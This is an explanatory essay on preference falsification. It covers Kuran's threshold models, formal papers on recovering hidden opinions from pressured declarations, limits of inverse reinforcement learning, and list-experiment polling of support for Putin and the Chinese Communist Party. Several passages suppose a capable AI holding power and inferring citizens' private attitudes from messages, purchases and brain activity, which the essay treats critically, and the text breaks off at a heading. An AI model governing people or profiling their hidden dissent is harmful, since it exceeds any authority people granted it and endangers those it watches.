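# Can AI infer the private attitudes that people hide in public?

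## What is preference falsification, and why would a ruler want to see through it?

Preference falsification means misrepresenting one's private preferences because of perceived social or political pressure. The economist Timur Kuran developed the idea in the 1980s and expanded on it in his book *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). The book's main cases, as the political philosopher Loren Lomasky describes them, are the sudden collapse of communist governments in Eastern Europe, the long survival of the Indian caste system and the rarity of open opposition to affirmative action in the United States. Kuran has used the idea mainly to explain why governments with apparently solid support fall without warning. In *Now out of Never* (1991), he argues that East Europeans who hid their dislike of communist rule "misled everyone, including themselves" about the chances of a successful uprising.

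Researchers can use AI systems to look for signs of people's private attitudes in what they write and do. A much more capable system might one day govern people who have good reason to tell it they are happy even if they are not.

Kuran distinguishes between private and public preferences. A *private preference* is what someone would express without social or political pressure. Kuran (1987), in *Chameleon voters and public choice*, describes it more concretely as the preference the person would express in a secret ballot. A *public preference* is what the person expresses to others. Private opinion is the distribution of private preferences across a population, and public opinion is the distribution of public ones. If respondents to a telephone poll suspect that the police are listening, the poll therefore measures public opinion, no matter how well the pollster draws the sample. A *falsifier*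 is someone whose public preference on an issue differs from their private one, though they may be candid about everything else.

Perceived pressure is enough to make people falsify their preferences. A government that has never punished a critic will still hear false praise if people believe it might punish them, or if they fear their colleagues more than the police. Someone whom propaganda has convinced is not falsifying, since she would say the same thing in private. Falsification can also make a government look less popular than it is. Gimelstein's (2013) summary of the article *Now out of Never* describes communist officials who gave way to the opposition in 1989 under pressure not to support the old order.

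### Three payoffs

In Kuran's account, a person deciding what to say in public has three things at stake. The first is whether the government or policy she prefers prevails. The second is her reputation, meaning how others reward or punish her for the position she declares. The third is the satisfaction of speaking her mind, which Kuran calls integrity. When she pretends, she gives up that satisfaction and feels some psychological discomfort.

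The outcome may matter enormously to her and still have almost no effect on what she says. One voice among millions barely shifts the result. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, therefore drops the outcome from the calculation and keeps the other two payoffs. He places every political position on a line from 0, the government's programme, to 1, the opposition's. If a person's private preference is *x* and her public preference is *y*, the value to her of declaring *y* is

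V(y | x) = R(y) + N(1 − |x − y|)

Here R is the reputational payoff and N is the integrity payoff, which grows as a person's declared position gets closer to their private one. The reputational payoff for backing either side rises with the share of people who already back it, because supporters give one another company and a sense of importance.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a convinced opponent of the government gains 5 units of reputation by praising it and 1 by criticising it, but loses 3 units of integrity if she praises it. Her net gain is 2 from praise and 1 from criticism, so she praises the government. If the opposition then grows until praise brings 3 units of reputation and criticism brings 2, her net gain from praise falls to zero and she criticises the government instead, even though her private preference hasn't changed.

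The integrity payoff matters for *attitude inference*, the estimation of private attitudes from evidence other than a free and direct statement. Kuran contrasts his model with an earlier theory of revolution by the economist Gordon Tullock, in which people respond only to personal gain and loss. Under Tullock's theory, a monarchist and a republican who face the same incentives act alike, so nobody could tell them apart by watching. Kuran's counterexample is Iran. Many of the Shah's supporters went over to Ayatollah Khomeini's camp as the monarchy weakened, but not all at once, and some held out at great peril even after the Shah's fall. On Kuran's reading, those who preferred the Shah most strongly stayed longest because pretending was hardest for them. The episode fits the theory but does not really test it, since nobody had measured those supporters' private preferences beforehand. If Kuran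 is right, though, private preferences do show in people's behavior, at least once the incentives begin to shift.

Falsification also comes in degrees. Someone at 0.4 on the line would like a fair amount of change, but Kuran's simplified model leaves her no attractive middle position, so she must side with the government or the opposition. If she sides with the government, her public position is 0.4 away from her private one. Whether a ruler should count her as an opponent depends on how much desire for change the ruler treats as opposition. The model takes her private preference as given, though it is disputed whether people's private preferences are that settled. Kuran himself argues that falsification distorts public discussion, which in turn changes what people want.

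### Why unanimity can be fragile

Because the reward for dissent depends on how many others dissent, each person has a tipping point. The sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978), writing about riots, called this a threshold and defined it as the proportion of the group a person would have to see join before joining too. Instigators have a threshold of 0 per cent, and people who would never join have a threshold of 100 per cent.

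In a group of ten people with thresholds of 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100 per cent, the person at 0 speaks out alone, which brings open opposition to 10 per cent. Nobody else has a threshold that low, so opposition stays there. But if an official insults one of the two people at 20 and her threshold drops to 10, she speaks out too, and opposition reaches 20 per cent. That is enough for the other person at 20, who raises it to 30 per cent, and then for the person at 30. This continues up the list until nine of the ten have spoken out, all except the person at 100.

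The average threshold has fallen only from 47 to 46 per cent, but open opposition has risen from 10 to 90 per cent. A ruler who knew the average to within a couple of points could not have used it to foresee that rise. A high threshold also does not show that someone is content. Kuran notes that it may reflect unusual vulnerability to social pressure.

*Sparks and prairie fires* extends the reasoning to large populations. Kuran gives influential people more weight, so a lieutenant in the capital counts for more than a peasant in an isolated region. He draws several imaginary societies. In the four below, everyone outside the party leaderships publicly backs the government at the start. The societies differ in how much opposition people would have to *expect* before a bandwagon began, and in where it would end. Kuran measures "revolutionary potential" as the size of the eventual shift minus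 the size of the push needed to start it.

| Society | Expected opposition needed to start a bandwagon | Open opposition afterwards | Revolutionary potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | no level is enough | 0% | 0 |
| B | above 50% | 80% | 0.3 |
| C | above 20% | 100% | 0.8 |
| D | above 15% | 100% | 0.85 |

In society A, if everyone expected 70 per cent of the population to oppose the government publicly, only 20 per cent would find it worthwhile to do so, and expectations would fall back towards zero. In society D, a fifth of the population, weighted by influence, privately holds views at the opposition's extreme, yet nobody speaks out. A ruler who sees only public behaviour cannot tell the four societies apart.

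Kuran chose these figures to illustrate an argument and did not estimate them from any country. The theory is also hard to refute. Nobody can observe thresholds in advance, so the theory fits both a regime that falls suddenly and one that everybody hates but that never falls. Testimony after a regime falls is little help, because people who joined the opposition late tend to claim that they had always belonged to it. Gimelstein lists this tendency among the points of Kuran's argument, and it would lead a historian to overstate how much falsification there had been.

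### The dictator's dilemma

Rulers have badly misjudged their support. Kuran, drawing on Tocqueville's history, reports that on the eve of 1789 Louis XVI thought his strongest support came from the middle class, which soon became the main force behind the revolt. Two days before the Russian monarchy fell in 1917, the Tsarina dismissed a general strike in the capital as "a hooligan movement", and the Tsar apparently believed until his last day in power that his opponents were too weak to succeed. A CIA study from September 1977 found the Shah's position in Iran very secure. In June 1978, seven months before he left the country, the Shah himself still thought the demonstrators came from a fanatical fringe.

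Flattery at court cannot fully explain the rulers' mistakes, because their enemies were wrong too. Khomeini told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would suppress the unrest. Lenin told an audience in Switzerland in early 1917 that older men like himself would not live to see Russia's revolution. Both men had every reason to look for hidden opposition and no courtiers to mislead them. In Kuran's account, discontented people who stay silent hide their discontent from one another as well as from the government. But ignorance or wishful thinking could also have caused some of these mistakes, and the historical record does not clearly separate the causes.

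The economist Ronald Wintrobe named the ruler's side of the problem the "dictator's dilemma," which he sets out in *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998). Fear silences critics, but it also leads both supporters and opponents to claim to be loyal. The more people fear a ruler, the less he can learn from their professions of loyalty, and the less reason he has to feel safe. Further repression may keep opponents off the streets for longer, but it leaves him knowing even less about how many there are.

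Loosening control is also dangerous. In Kuran's model, revealing that many people privately oppose the government can itself start the bandwagon. A ruler therefore has a motive to find out what people think and keep it from everyone else. The communist government of Czechoslovakia commissioned opinion research, and Kuran cites a warning in every issue of its official bulletin that the contents were for poll-takers and their collaborators, and "not even for your friends and acquaintances". Attitude inference would suit such a ruler well because it can be done without questioning people publicly or publishing the results.

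### A ruler that means well

Suppose a very capable, well-meaning AI holds power instead of a human ruler and wants to know whether people accept its rule. It has far more evidence than the Shah had: messages, purchases, faces, and perhaps recordings of brain activity. Suppose too that it would act on the answer by changing course, or even by giving up power if most people privately wanted it gone.

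An AI ruler's good intentions would not be enough to make people candid, because citizens cannot observe those intentions, only that the AI controls much of what they need and may remember what they say. In Kuran's model, a party's ordinary supporters also reward conformity, as its leaders do. Even if an AI abolished every punishment for dissent, people who criticised it could still lose friends in their offices and villages. A citizen who expects her answer to have no effect on whether the AI stays in power has little reason to resist these pressures except her integrity.

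A ruler could also learn what people privately think by holding a secret ballot. Kuran treats secret voting as a cure for the case in which a policy that few people privately favour wins strong public support, and he asks why societies might still fail to adopt it. The cure works only if voters believe their votes are secret. If an AI can infer people's attitudes from everything else they do, they will be hard to persuade that it won't work out how they voted.

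What the AI needs to find out also depends on how it intends to use the answer. It might want to estimate the share of opponents in the population, which doesn't require identifying anyone, and survey researchers have techniques for this that protect individual respondents. It might want to identify each opponent, which requires judging every citizen individually. Or it might want to establish that people consent to its rule.

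A method can accurately estimate how many people hold a hidden attitude and still fail to identify who they are. Suppose 50 people in a population of 1,000 privately oppose an AI ruler, and a method correctly classifies 90 per cent of opponents and 90 per cent of supporters. It will flag 45 of the 50 opponents and 95 of the 950 supporters, so fewer than a third of the 140 people flagged are opponents. But if the AI knows the method's error rates, it can calculate the true share of opponents. The 14 per cent flagged must equal 0.9 times the share of opponents plus 0.1 times the share of supporters, which is true only if 5 per cent are opponents. A dictator hunting for plotters needs the names, but an AI that only wants to know whether it should stay in power needs just the share and would not have to compile a list.

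Measurement may not be able to establish consent. Someone may privately prefer the AI to every available alternative without ever having agreed to its rule, much as a patient may think highly of a surgeon without having authorised the operation. *Inferred support* is support that a ruler estimates from evidence and that people have not declared themselves. Such an estimate could be accurate for every citizen and still not show whether anyone had given the AI permission to govern.

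## Can private opinions be recovered from falsified ones even in principle?

An observer can learn what people privately think only if people who think differently also behave differently in some way. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, makes this precise. In terms of odds, it is

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

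The likelihood ratio for whether a citizen opposes the ruler is the rate at which opponents produce the evidence divided by the rate at which supporters produce it. Suppose 5 per cent of citizens are opponents. This is the *base rate*, the share of a population that has the attitude the observer is looking for, and it puts the odds that a citizen is an opponent at 1 to 19. If 30 per cent of opponents stay away from rallies but only 10 per cent of supporters do, the likelihood ratio for staying away is 3. When a citizen stays away from a rally, the odds that she is an opponent become 3 to 19, and the probability rises from 5 per cent to about 14 per cent.

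If everybody attends, supporters and opponents behave identically (they are *pooling*), so attendance doesn't reveal who is which. The likelihood ratio is 1, so seeing someone attend leaves the odds that they are a supporter unchanged, even after a thousand rallies. A more intelligent observer couldn't infer more from attendance, because the two groups don't differ in it.

Opponents who attend rallies alongside supporters may still differ from them in what they read, whom they avoid or how long they clap. A proof that an AI could never identify opponents would have to show that they match supporters on every signal the AI can collect. If pretending is as uncomfortable as Kuran thinks, the two groups should differ on at least one.

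Complete pooling is an extreme case, though. Pressure may only narrow the difference between the two groups, so that opponents still praise the ruler somewhat less often than supporters do. Two mathematical papers address how much an observer can recover then.

### Estimating opinion when people sometimes lie

*Inference in Opinion Dynamics under Social Pressure* (Jadbabaie, Makur and colleagues, 2021) models a population in which everyone has a fixed private preference, called an "inherent" opinion, that is either 0 or 1 and hidden from everyone else. In each round, everyone also announces a public preference, called a "declared" opinion, which may be a lie. The observer sees only the declared opinions.

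People lie in this model because of what they have heard others declare. After many rounds, a person's odds of telling the truth are approximately

chance of truth ÷ chance of lying = γ × (declarations heard that agree with her) ÷ (declarations heard that disagree)

The honesty parameter γ (gamma) is the number of times someone tells the truth for every lie when they have heard both views equally often. The authors assume that γ is greater than 1, that it is the same for everyone and that the observer knows it. To keep the mathematics manageable, they also assume that everyone hears everyone else.

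Suppose γ = 3 and 60 per cent of people privately hold view 1. If people had heard both views equally often, each would tell the truth 75 per cent of the time, and 55 per cent of declarations would be for view 1. That small majority makes view 1 easier to declare and view 0 harder, so it grows until 70 per cent of declarations are for view 1. At that point, the odds that someone who holds view 1 will declare it are 3 × 70 ÷ 30, or 7 to 1, which is 87.5 per cent of the time. People who hold view 0 declare view 1 instead 43.75 per cent of the time. The share of declarations for view 1 then stays at 70 per cent, because 60 per cent of 87.5 plus 40 per cent of 43.75 is 70.

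Public opinion therefore overstates the majority by ten points, and by a predictable amount. If *d* is the long-run share of declarations for view 1, the authors' estimate of the true share is

(d × (γ − 1) + 1) ÷ (γ + 1)

With *d* at 0.7 and γ at 3, this is 2.4 ÷ 4, or 60 per cent, which is correct. The observer can also identify which view each person holds, because over many rounds the share of a person's declarations that favour view 1 settles at 87.5 per cent if they hold it and 43.75 per cent if they don't. A single declaration is much weaker evidence. People who hold view 1 are only twice as likely to declare it as people who don't, so declaring it has a likelihood ratio of 2.

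The observer also has to average over many rounds. Jadbabaie and colleagues show that even when everyone privately agrees, a poll from a single round, however late, cannot reliably reveal which view they hold, because chance can make any round misleading.

The method stops giving an exact answer when the majority is too large. If 80 per cent privately hold view 1 and γ is still 3, declarations do not settle into a stable mix. The minority hear view 1 so often that their chance of telling the truth shrinks towards zero, and the share of declarations for view 1 tends to 100 per cent. The formula then gives (1 × 2 + 1) ÷ 4, or 75 per cent. It would give the same figure if the true share were 76 or 99 per cent, so it shows only that at least 75 per cent hold view 1. The more honest people are, the larger the majority can be before the estimate stops being exact. The limit is 90 per cent when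 γ is 9 and 60 per cent when γ is 1.5.

That lower bound depends on the model's assumption that all the pressure comes from fellow citizens, whom everybody hears equally, and none from the police. Under that assumption, near-unanimous praise for a ruler implies that most people privately approve. Without it, public unanimity can hide a good deal of opposition, as it did in Kuran's imaginary societies.

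### Near-unanimous populations

*Estimating True Beliefs in Opinion Dynamics with Social Pressure* (Tang, Adler and colleagues, 2023) addresses the case where the earlier method failed. In its model, people influence one another through any fixed network, so a person may hear only some of their neighbours, and people differ in how strongly they resist pressure. The observer doesn't know anyone's resistance in advance. The paper proves that an observer with a long enough history of declarations will still work out every individual's belief, even in populations that approach unanimity.

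The observer uses maximum likelihood, a standard method of choosing the values that make the observed data most probable. For beliefs, this means comparing how often a person declared view 1 with how often she would have declared it if she had no leaning and merely echoed her neighbours in proportion to what she had heard. If she declared it more often, the observer concludes that she privately holds view 1, and if less often, view 0.

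Suppose a citizen has to state her view of the government at a weekly meeting for ten years, a total of 520 statements. The table shows how many of these the model predicts will be critical, on average, if the level of praise around her stays constant and she favours her own side by a factor of 3.

| Share of statements around her that are praise | Private opponent | No leaning | Private supporter |
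|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 130 | 52 | 19 |
| 98% | 30 | 10 | 3.5 |
| 99.9% | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

When 98 per cent of the statements an observer hears are praise, she can easily tell opponents from supporters after ten years of meetings. At 99.9 per cent she can't, because about a fifth of opponents would never criticise the government in that time. Praise is then almost worthless as evidence, since both groups offer it at nearly the same rate. A criticism is still about nine times as likely to come from an opponent as from a supporter, but she hears very few of them.

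The two results are compatible because the methods use the declarations differently. Jadbabaie and colleagues base their estimate on each person's long-run average, which approaches the same value for everyone when declarations are nearly unanimous. If opponents criticise in 0.3 per cent of their statements and supporters in 0.03 per cent, both averages round to 100 per cent praise. Tang and colleagues preserve the difference by counting the exceptions and comparing them with the number expected from each person's surroundings. The earlier paper's claim that estimation is impossible when there is a large majority therefore holds for its own averaging method, but not for every method that uses the same declarations.

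Recovery is also easier because the minority stop voicing their real opinions very slowly, and "always lie" only in the limit of infinite time. In the example with 80 per cent on one side and γ at 3, Tang and colleagues' formula for the speed of convergence implies that a history a thousand times longer reduces the share of dissenting declarations only to about two-fifths of what it was.

A more general network can produce near-unanimity that most people privately reject. For example, ten people might each listen only to a local leader, who listens to all ten. The ten dislike the government and give criticism twice the weight of praise. The leader likes it and gives criticism a fifth of the weight of praise. Under Tang and colleagues' condition for consensus, the group drifts towards constant praise because the product of these weights, 2 × 1/5, is less than 1. Yet ten of its eleven members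 privately disagree. An observer who inferred support from the size of the public majority would be badly wrong, but one who counted the exceptions to the praise would eventually find all ten opponents.

The observer can have to wait a long time to recover private opinions. Cutting the chance of error from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 roughly doubles the paper's upper limit on the waiting time when public opinion stays divided, and roughly triples it in the group of eleven. The paper doesn't establish whether the true waiting time is shorter.

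The result also depends on how quickly dissent dies out. In the model, people respond to everything they have ever heard, so an early criticism never entirely loses its influence. The chance that someone speaks against the consensus in round *t* therefore falls no faster than in proportion to 1/t. Since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, everybody makes contrary declarations infinitely often, and the evidence keeps accumulating. If the chance fell in proportion to 1/t² instead, the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … would never exceed about 1.64, so the total evidence would be finite and an unlucky observer using the same method might never learn the truth. Tang and colleagues note that this could happen, for example, if new people joined the network in every round.

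### The assumptions behind both results

Both papers prove theorems about an idealised population, and Tang and colleagues say that how well the model matches real social pressure is an important open question. Several of the idealised features make it easier for an observer to recover private opinions.

In both papers, private beliefs and the network never change. The observer knows who hears whom, sees every declaration, and knows the form that pressure takes, including exactly how hearing more of one view makes people more likely to declare it. The observer also has a long history to work from. Tang and colleagues simulated networks for up to 100,000 rounds, whereas a citizen who stated her opinion weekly from the age of 20 to 80 would do so about 3,100 times. In real life, someone who criticised a harsh government in 30 of 520 meetings might also be jailed before the meetings were over.

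The model assumes that nobody tries to mislead the observer. The method works because opponents express slightly more criticism than their surroundings would predict. An opponent who knew this could appear neutral by matching her neighbours exactly, or appear to be a supporter by praising the government a little more than they do.

Tang and colleagues also note that the same equations can describe people who honestly update their beliefs after hearing others but keep a bias towards their original view. Consider a woman who first opposed the government and now praises it 95 per cent of the time. She may be falsifying her opinion in most of those statements, or she may have come to believe most of what she says while keeping some of her old opposition. Both accounts give the same probability to every sequence of declarations, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1. The estimator would therefore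 show which way she leans but not whether she is pretending. An observer would need some other kind of evidence to tell lying from a real change of mind, assuming that people's attitudes are definite enough for the distinction to apply.

### From behaviour to wishes

The observer in these papers knows how people turn private opinions into public statements. An observer without that knowledge would have to infer both the opinions and the process from behaviour alone. Machine learning researchers call a version of this problem inverse reinforcement learning. An AI system watches someone act and tries to infer her *reward function*, which assigns a number to each action in each situation according to how much she wants it.

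*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour cannot reveal a person's preferences without further assumptions. This holds even if the observer already knows her whole *policy*, meaning what she would do in every possible situation. The observer must still split the policy into a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a *planner*, the process, rational or not, that leads from her wishes to her actions. For any policy and any reward function, some planner connects them.

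The one-line proof is to choose a planner that ignores the person's wishes and always produces the behaviour she actually shows. For example, a woman who applauds the ruler in public and curses him at home might want him gone and act sensibly to protect herself. She might also want to do exactly what she does at each moment. She might want the opposite of everything she does and choose badly every time, or she might want nothing and act from habit. All four accounts fit everything she does or ever would do.

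The second half of the paper argues that Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations, does not rule out the last three, though most people would find them silly. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and by this measure the silly explanations are very simple. Given a program for the woman's behaviour, adding "and she wants whatever she does" takes only a little extra code. Reversing both her wishes and her planner takes two minus signs, so the claim that she hates the ruler and acts sensibly is about as complex as the claim that she loves him and systematically defeats her own purposes.

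A realistic account probably needs a longer program, since it would have to specify each of her biases and how strong it is. One example is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects how much people will pay for something. The authors ask why this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They argue that the realistic account needs a longer program, but they don't prove it and call it a conjecture. Their measure also depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the realistic account was the shortest, though they argue that this would not be true of reasonable languages.

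An AI that acted on its reading of people's wishes could therefore be badly mistaken. The paper uses an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the AI does, at least one reward function consistent with the person's behaviour would make its error at least half as bad as the worst possible error.

The theorem bears only indirectly on preference falsification. An observer who knew the woman's complete policy would know how she would behave in any situation, including what she would express without pressure. Armstrong and Mindermann's result would only stop that observer from inferring what she wants in some deeper sense. But no real observer knows anyone's complete policy. If people are always under pressure, the observer has to predict how they would behave in a situation it has never seen. For that it needs a theory of how their wishes and fears produce their actions, which the theorem shows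 cannot come from behaviour alone.

### Adding assumptions and data

Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that the task is hopeless. They point out that people judge one another's wishes all the time and often agree, so people must share some assumptions that they did not learn purely from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* because they concern what counts as roughly rational behaviour and which wishes are plausible. For example, an observer who assumes that people generally don't work against their own aims can reject the account in which the woman loves the ruler and curses him by mistake.

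An inference method can also model the mistakes people make. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman model people who may have false beliefs and may overvalue immediate rewards. Their program infers a simulated person's preferences, beliefs and biases together from how she moves around a simple grid. A few actions often fit several combinations, and human volunteers who saw the same actions also gave a range of explanations, which the model reproduced. In politics, someone who stays home on election day may be content, may wrongly think the polls have closed, or may keep putting off the trip. The method can represent these possibilities and use further observations to choose among them, but only if its designers included them.

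*Human irrationality* (2021) reports that people's irrational behaviour can reveal more about what they want than rational behaviour would, provided the observer models the irrationality correctly. Someone who always chose the better of two options would reveal only which one she preferred. If she sometimes chose wrongly, but less often when she cared more, her mistakes would also show how much she cared. Falsifiers' lapses are useful to an observer for a similar reason. But an observer who wrongly assumes that people are rational can end up with worse estimates than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial guess. Armstrong and Mindermann show that behaviour alone cannot provide the correct model of people's irrationality.

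Extra data can narrow the possible explanations for what people say. A researcher could study people whose aims she already knows, such as players paid to win a game, and use their mistakes to learn how people in general turn aims into actions. She could also compare what the same people do under strong and weak pressure. If praise for a ruler drops sharply whenever listeners leave the room, most people would conclude that fear had produced some of it. They would be assuming that people are more sincere when they have less to fear. This is very plausible, but the data would fit equally well if people became insincere in private.

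Disputes about what citizens "really" want are decided by assumptions about which behaviour reflects people's wishes. A ruler who treats protest as an irrational lapse and applause as a true expression of people's wishes has a theory that fits the behaviour. Any objection to that theory must rest on a view about what people are like, and a ruler who wants to hear that they are popular has an obvious motive to choose a different view.

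### Limits of skill and limits of information

A more capable observer would gain most where evidence is weak and scattered. If an AI found 50 unrelated habits, each 1.2 times as common among opponents as among supporters, the combined likelihood ratio for a citizen with all 50 would be 1.2^50, or about 9,100. Even if only 5 per cent of the population were opponents, the probability that she is one would be 99.8 per cent. A human analyst would probably overlook every one of these habits. A capable AI could find them, recognise when several share a cause and should not be counted separately, and allow for differences in how people respond to pressure. If an observer fails because it lacks these abilities, the limit is one of skill, which better systems should reduce.

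The calculation depends on the figure of 1.2 being right. If the habits were in fact equally common in both groups, the AI would reach an almost certain conclusion about the citizen from habits that carry no information about her private attitude. Checking the figure requires *ground truth*, the independently known correct answer against which an inference is scored. Here, that means some people whose private attitudes are known by other means. Where everyone feels watched, there may be no such people. The AI could use figures from a freer society, but only by assuming that opponents in both places give themselves away in the same way.

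Better analysis cannot make up for missing evidence. If supporters and opponents look the same in everything the AI can observe, it can rely only on the base rate, the overall share of people who are supporters, and it may not know even that. Similarly, if a citizen's statements over ten years happen to contain no criticism, no method can recover remarks she never made. No AI, however capable, can tell lying from a sincere change of mind if both would produce exactly the same record.

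New evidence might reveal private opinions even where better analysis of the existing evidence cannot. An AI in power could reduce the pressure on people and see whether their statements changed, or look for a signal that differs between people who mean what they say and people who don't. Either approach would change people's circumstances or intrude further into their lives, and the AI would still have to convince them that the pressure had really gone. Even with unlimited evidence about behaviour, it would have to assume something about how people's wishes lead to their actions.

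## How do surveys measure opinions that people hide?

Survey researchers can ask about a ruler in a way that keeps the interviewer from knowing what any one respondent thinks. Respondents can then answer honestly at little risk, and researchers can still calculate how common the opinion is. Political scientists most often do this with a *list experiment*.

### The list experiment

Suppose a researcher wants to know how many people support their country's ruler. She draws a random sample of 2,000 people and splits it at random into a control group and a treatment group of 1,000 each. She reads the control group four harmless statements: I own a bicycle, I follow football, I drink tea every morning, I have a brother. Each person tells her how many of the statements are true of them, but not which ones. The average answer is 1.9. She reads the treatment group the same four statements plus a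 fifth, "I support the ruler", and their average answer is 2.6.

Since the lists were assigned at random, the harmless statements should contribute about 1.9 to the average in both groups. The other 0.7 in the treatment group's average comes from the fifth statement. Each supporter adds 1 to that group's total and everyone else adds 0, so about 70 per cent of people support the ruler.

When she asks the question directly, 85 per cent say they support him, 15 points more than the 70 per cent who do. The difference appears to be preference falsification. If every real supporter says so when asked, half of the 30 per cent who don't support him are pretending that they do.

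If someone in the treatment group answers "three", researchers can't tell from the data whether that person is a supporter. Only the extreme answers reveal a person's view, because a "five" can only come from a supporter and a "zero" only from someone who isn't one. A frightened opponent to whom none of the harmless statements applies may therefore say "one". Researchers try to prevent this by choosing harmless statements so that few people would accept all of them or reject all of them.

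### Dice and endorsements

*Randomised response* protects people by adding chance to their answers. The researcher asks "Do you oppose the ruler?" and each respondent rolls a die that nobody else can see. She says yes if it shows 1, says no if it shows 6, and otherwise tells the truth. If 30 per cent of respondents oppose the ruler, the share who say yes will be 1/6 + 4/6 × 30 per cent, or about 37 per cent, and the researcher can work backwards from 37 to 30. Anyone who says yes can claim to have rolled a 1, but this protects them only partly, because opponents say yes five times as often as supporters.

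An *endorsement experiment* measures opinions of a ruler without asking about him directly. One group rates a policy, such as a plan for new clinics, and another group rates the same policy after hearing that the ruler backs it. If 60 per cent approve in the first group and 52 per cent in the second, the ruler's endorsement has lowered approval by 8 points. This doesn't show how many people oppose him, since a few people who hate him or many who mildly dislike him could produce the same drop. Respondents may also feel obliged to praise anything the ruler backs.

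### Is Putin as popular as the polls say?

*Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2023) reports list experiments on support for Vladimir Putin from 2015 to 2022. The Levada Center, a Russian polling organisation, interviewed about 1,600 people face to face in most waves. In January 2015, the control group heard the names of three other politicians and supported 1.11 of them on average. The treatment group heard the same names plus Putin's and supported 1.92, which put Putin's estimated support at 81 per cent. When asked directly, 86 per cent said they supported him, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

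By 2021 the gap had grown to more than 20 points, and the list estimates had fallen below 50 per cent. Russians may have become more afraid to criticise Putin after the state jailed the opposition leader Alexei Navalny that January. But the researchers had also run *placebo* lists, in which the added name was someone Russians had no obvious reason to lie about, such as the Cuban leader Fidel Castro.

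| Survey | Person | Direct question | List experiment | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Putin | 86% | 79–81% | 5–7 |
| Early 2015 | Castro | 60% | 51% | 9 |
| June 2021 | Putin | 69% | 46–48% | 21–23 |
| March 2021 | Castro | 56% | 34% | 22 |
| June 2021 | Leonid Brezhnev, Soviet leader | 61% | 39% | 22 |
| June 2021 | Pavel Grudinin, Communist candidate | 30% | 18% | 12 |
| March 2021 | Navalny | 22% | 23% | −1 |
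| June 2022 | Putin | 84% | 63% | 21 |
| June 2022 | Castro | 54% | 40% | 14 |

Support for Castro and Brezhnev was lower when respondents were asked through a list instead of directly, and the drop was about as large as Putin's in 2021. Frye and colleagues attribute this to *artificial deflation*, respondents' tendency to undercount the items on a list, which gets worse as the list gets longer.

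Deflation could produce the whole gap in the invented example above. Suppose that nobody lies and that 85 per cent of people really support the ruler. Accurate counts would average 2.1 in the control group and 2.95 in the treatment group. Now suppose people overlook some items that apply to them, so that the share who count each item falls by 5 percentage points on the four-item list and 7 on the five-item list. The control average falls by 4 × 0.05 to 1.9, and the treatment average falls by 5 × 0.07 to 2.6. The researcher would again conclude that 70 per cent support the ruler and that many of the rest are lying.

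Putin's gap in June 2022, four months after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, was 7 points larger than Castro's. If Castro's gap measures deflation, falsification might explain those 7 points, but the margin of error is roughly 12 points either way. The researchers also used lists of statements, such as "I am satisfied with my income level", in place of politicians' names. The gap was then 29 points for Putin and 31 for Castro, so the same comparison leaves nothing for falsification to explain.

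Frye and colleagues conclude that Putin was probably about as popular as the polls suggested. They argue that anyone who disagrees must believe that Russians felt pressure to overstate their liking for Castro and Brezhnev but felt free to admit that they supported Navalny. Their own account also doesn't easily explain why Navalny's support didn't deflate. They suggest that he was much more popular than people would say, and that deflation offset this hidden support. They also accept that deflation may differ between politicians, in which case these lists can't measure anyone's popularity.

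Another source of doubt is that opponents may have been afraid to answer "zero". *Is Putin's popularity real?* (2016), an earlier article by the same researchers on the 2015 surveys, calculates Putin's support in the worst case, where everyone in the treatment group who claimed to support exactly one politician really supported none. His support would then have been 44 to 47 per cent. This is almost certainly too low, because 27 per cent of respondents said, when asked directly, that they supported Putin and none of the other three politicians on the list, and such people would honestly answer "one". However, the 27 per cent figure itself relies on direct answers, whose honesty is in dispute.

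Approval in direct polls has stayed high during the war. IStories (2024), a Russian news outlet, gives Levada's monthly approval figures for 2024 as 85 to 87 per cent. However, no wording of a question can reveal the opinions of people who refuse the interview, and the cooperation rate in the surveys that Frye and colleagues used fell from 54 per cent in June 2021 to 43 per cent in June 2022.

### Support for the Chinese Communist Party

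List experiments in China have mostly found larger gaps than the Russian ones did in 2015. *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States* (Robinson and Tannenberg, 2018) ran four in an online survey and found that direct questions overstated support for the regime by 16 to 22 points. The respondents were younger, richer and more urban than the general population. *Making the List* (Nicholson and Huang, 2022) also found that people consistently overreport political trust, but by only 5 to 14 points for trust in government.

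Two online surveys in China in June and November 2020 reached about 2,000 people each, with quotas to match the census on age, gender, income and province. In June, 94 per cent of respondents said they supported Xi Jinping's leadership when asked directly, but the list experiments estimated support at between 65 and 70 per cent. Between 85 and 89 per cent agreed that China's system of government is best when asked directly, compared with just over 50 per cent in the list experiments. Nearly 40 per cent indicated in the list experiments that fear of repression kept them from protesting. When asked directly, only 8 per cent of those unwilling to protest gave that reason.

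Deflation lowers every estimate, so it could explain some of the fall in support for Xi but not why more people admitted to fear. Random answering could produce both changes. With three harmless items, people who pick a number at random average 1.5 in the control group and 2 in the treatment group, which pulls the estimate towards 50 per cent whatever the true figure is. But about three-fifths of respondents would have to answer at random to bring 94 per cent down to 67, and the researchers left out the fastest and slowest tenths of respondents. Falsification therefore probably accounts for a good part of the gap.

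The researchers regard their estimates of 50 to 70 per cent as an upper limit on support for the Party, because some respondents may have distrusted even the list. The estimates are an upper limit only if there was little deflation. An earlier list experiment, part of an international survey, found no falsification in China. Its harmless items included facts that others could check, such as attending a sports match every week, which would have made the list protect respondents less. Interviewers in face-to-face surveys have also seen respondents count the items on their fingers.

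### A purge in Shanghai

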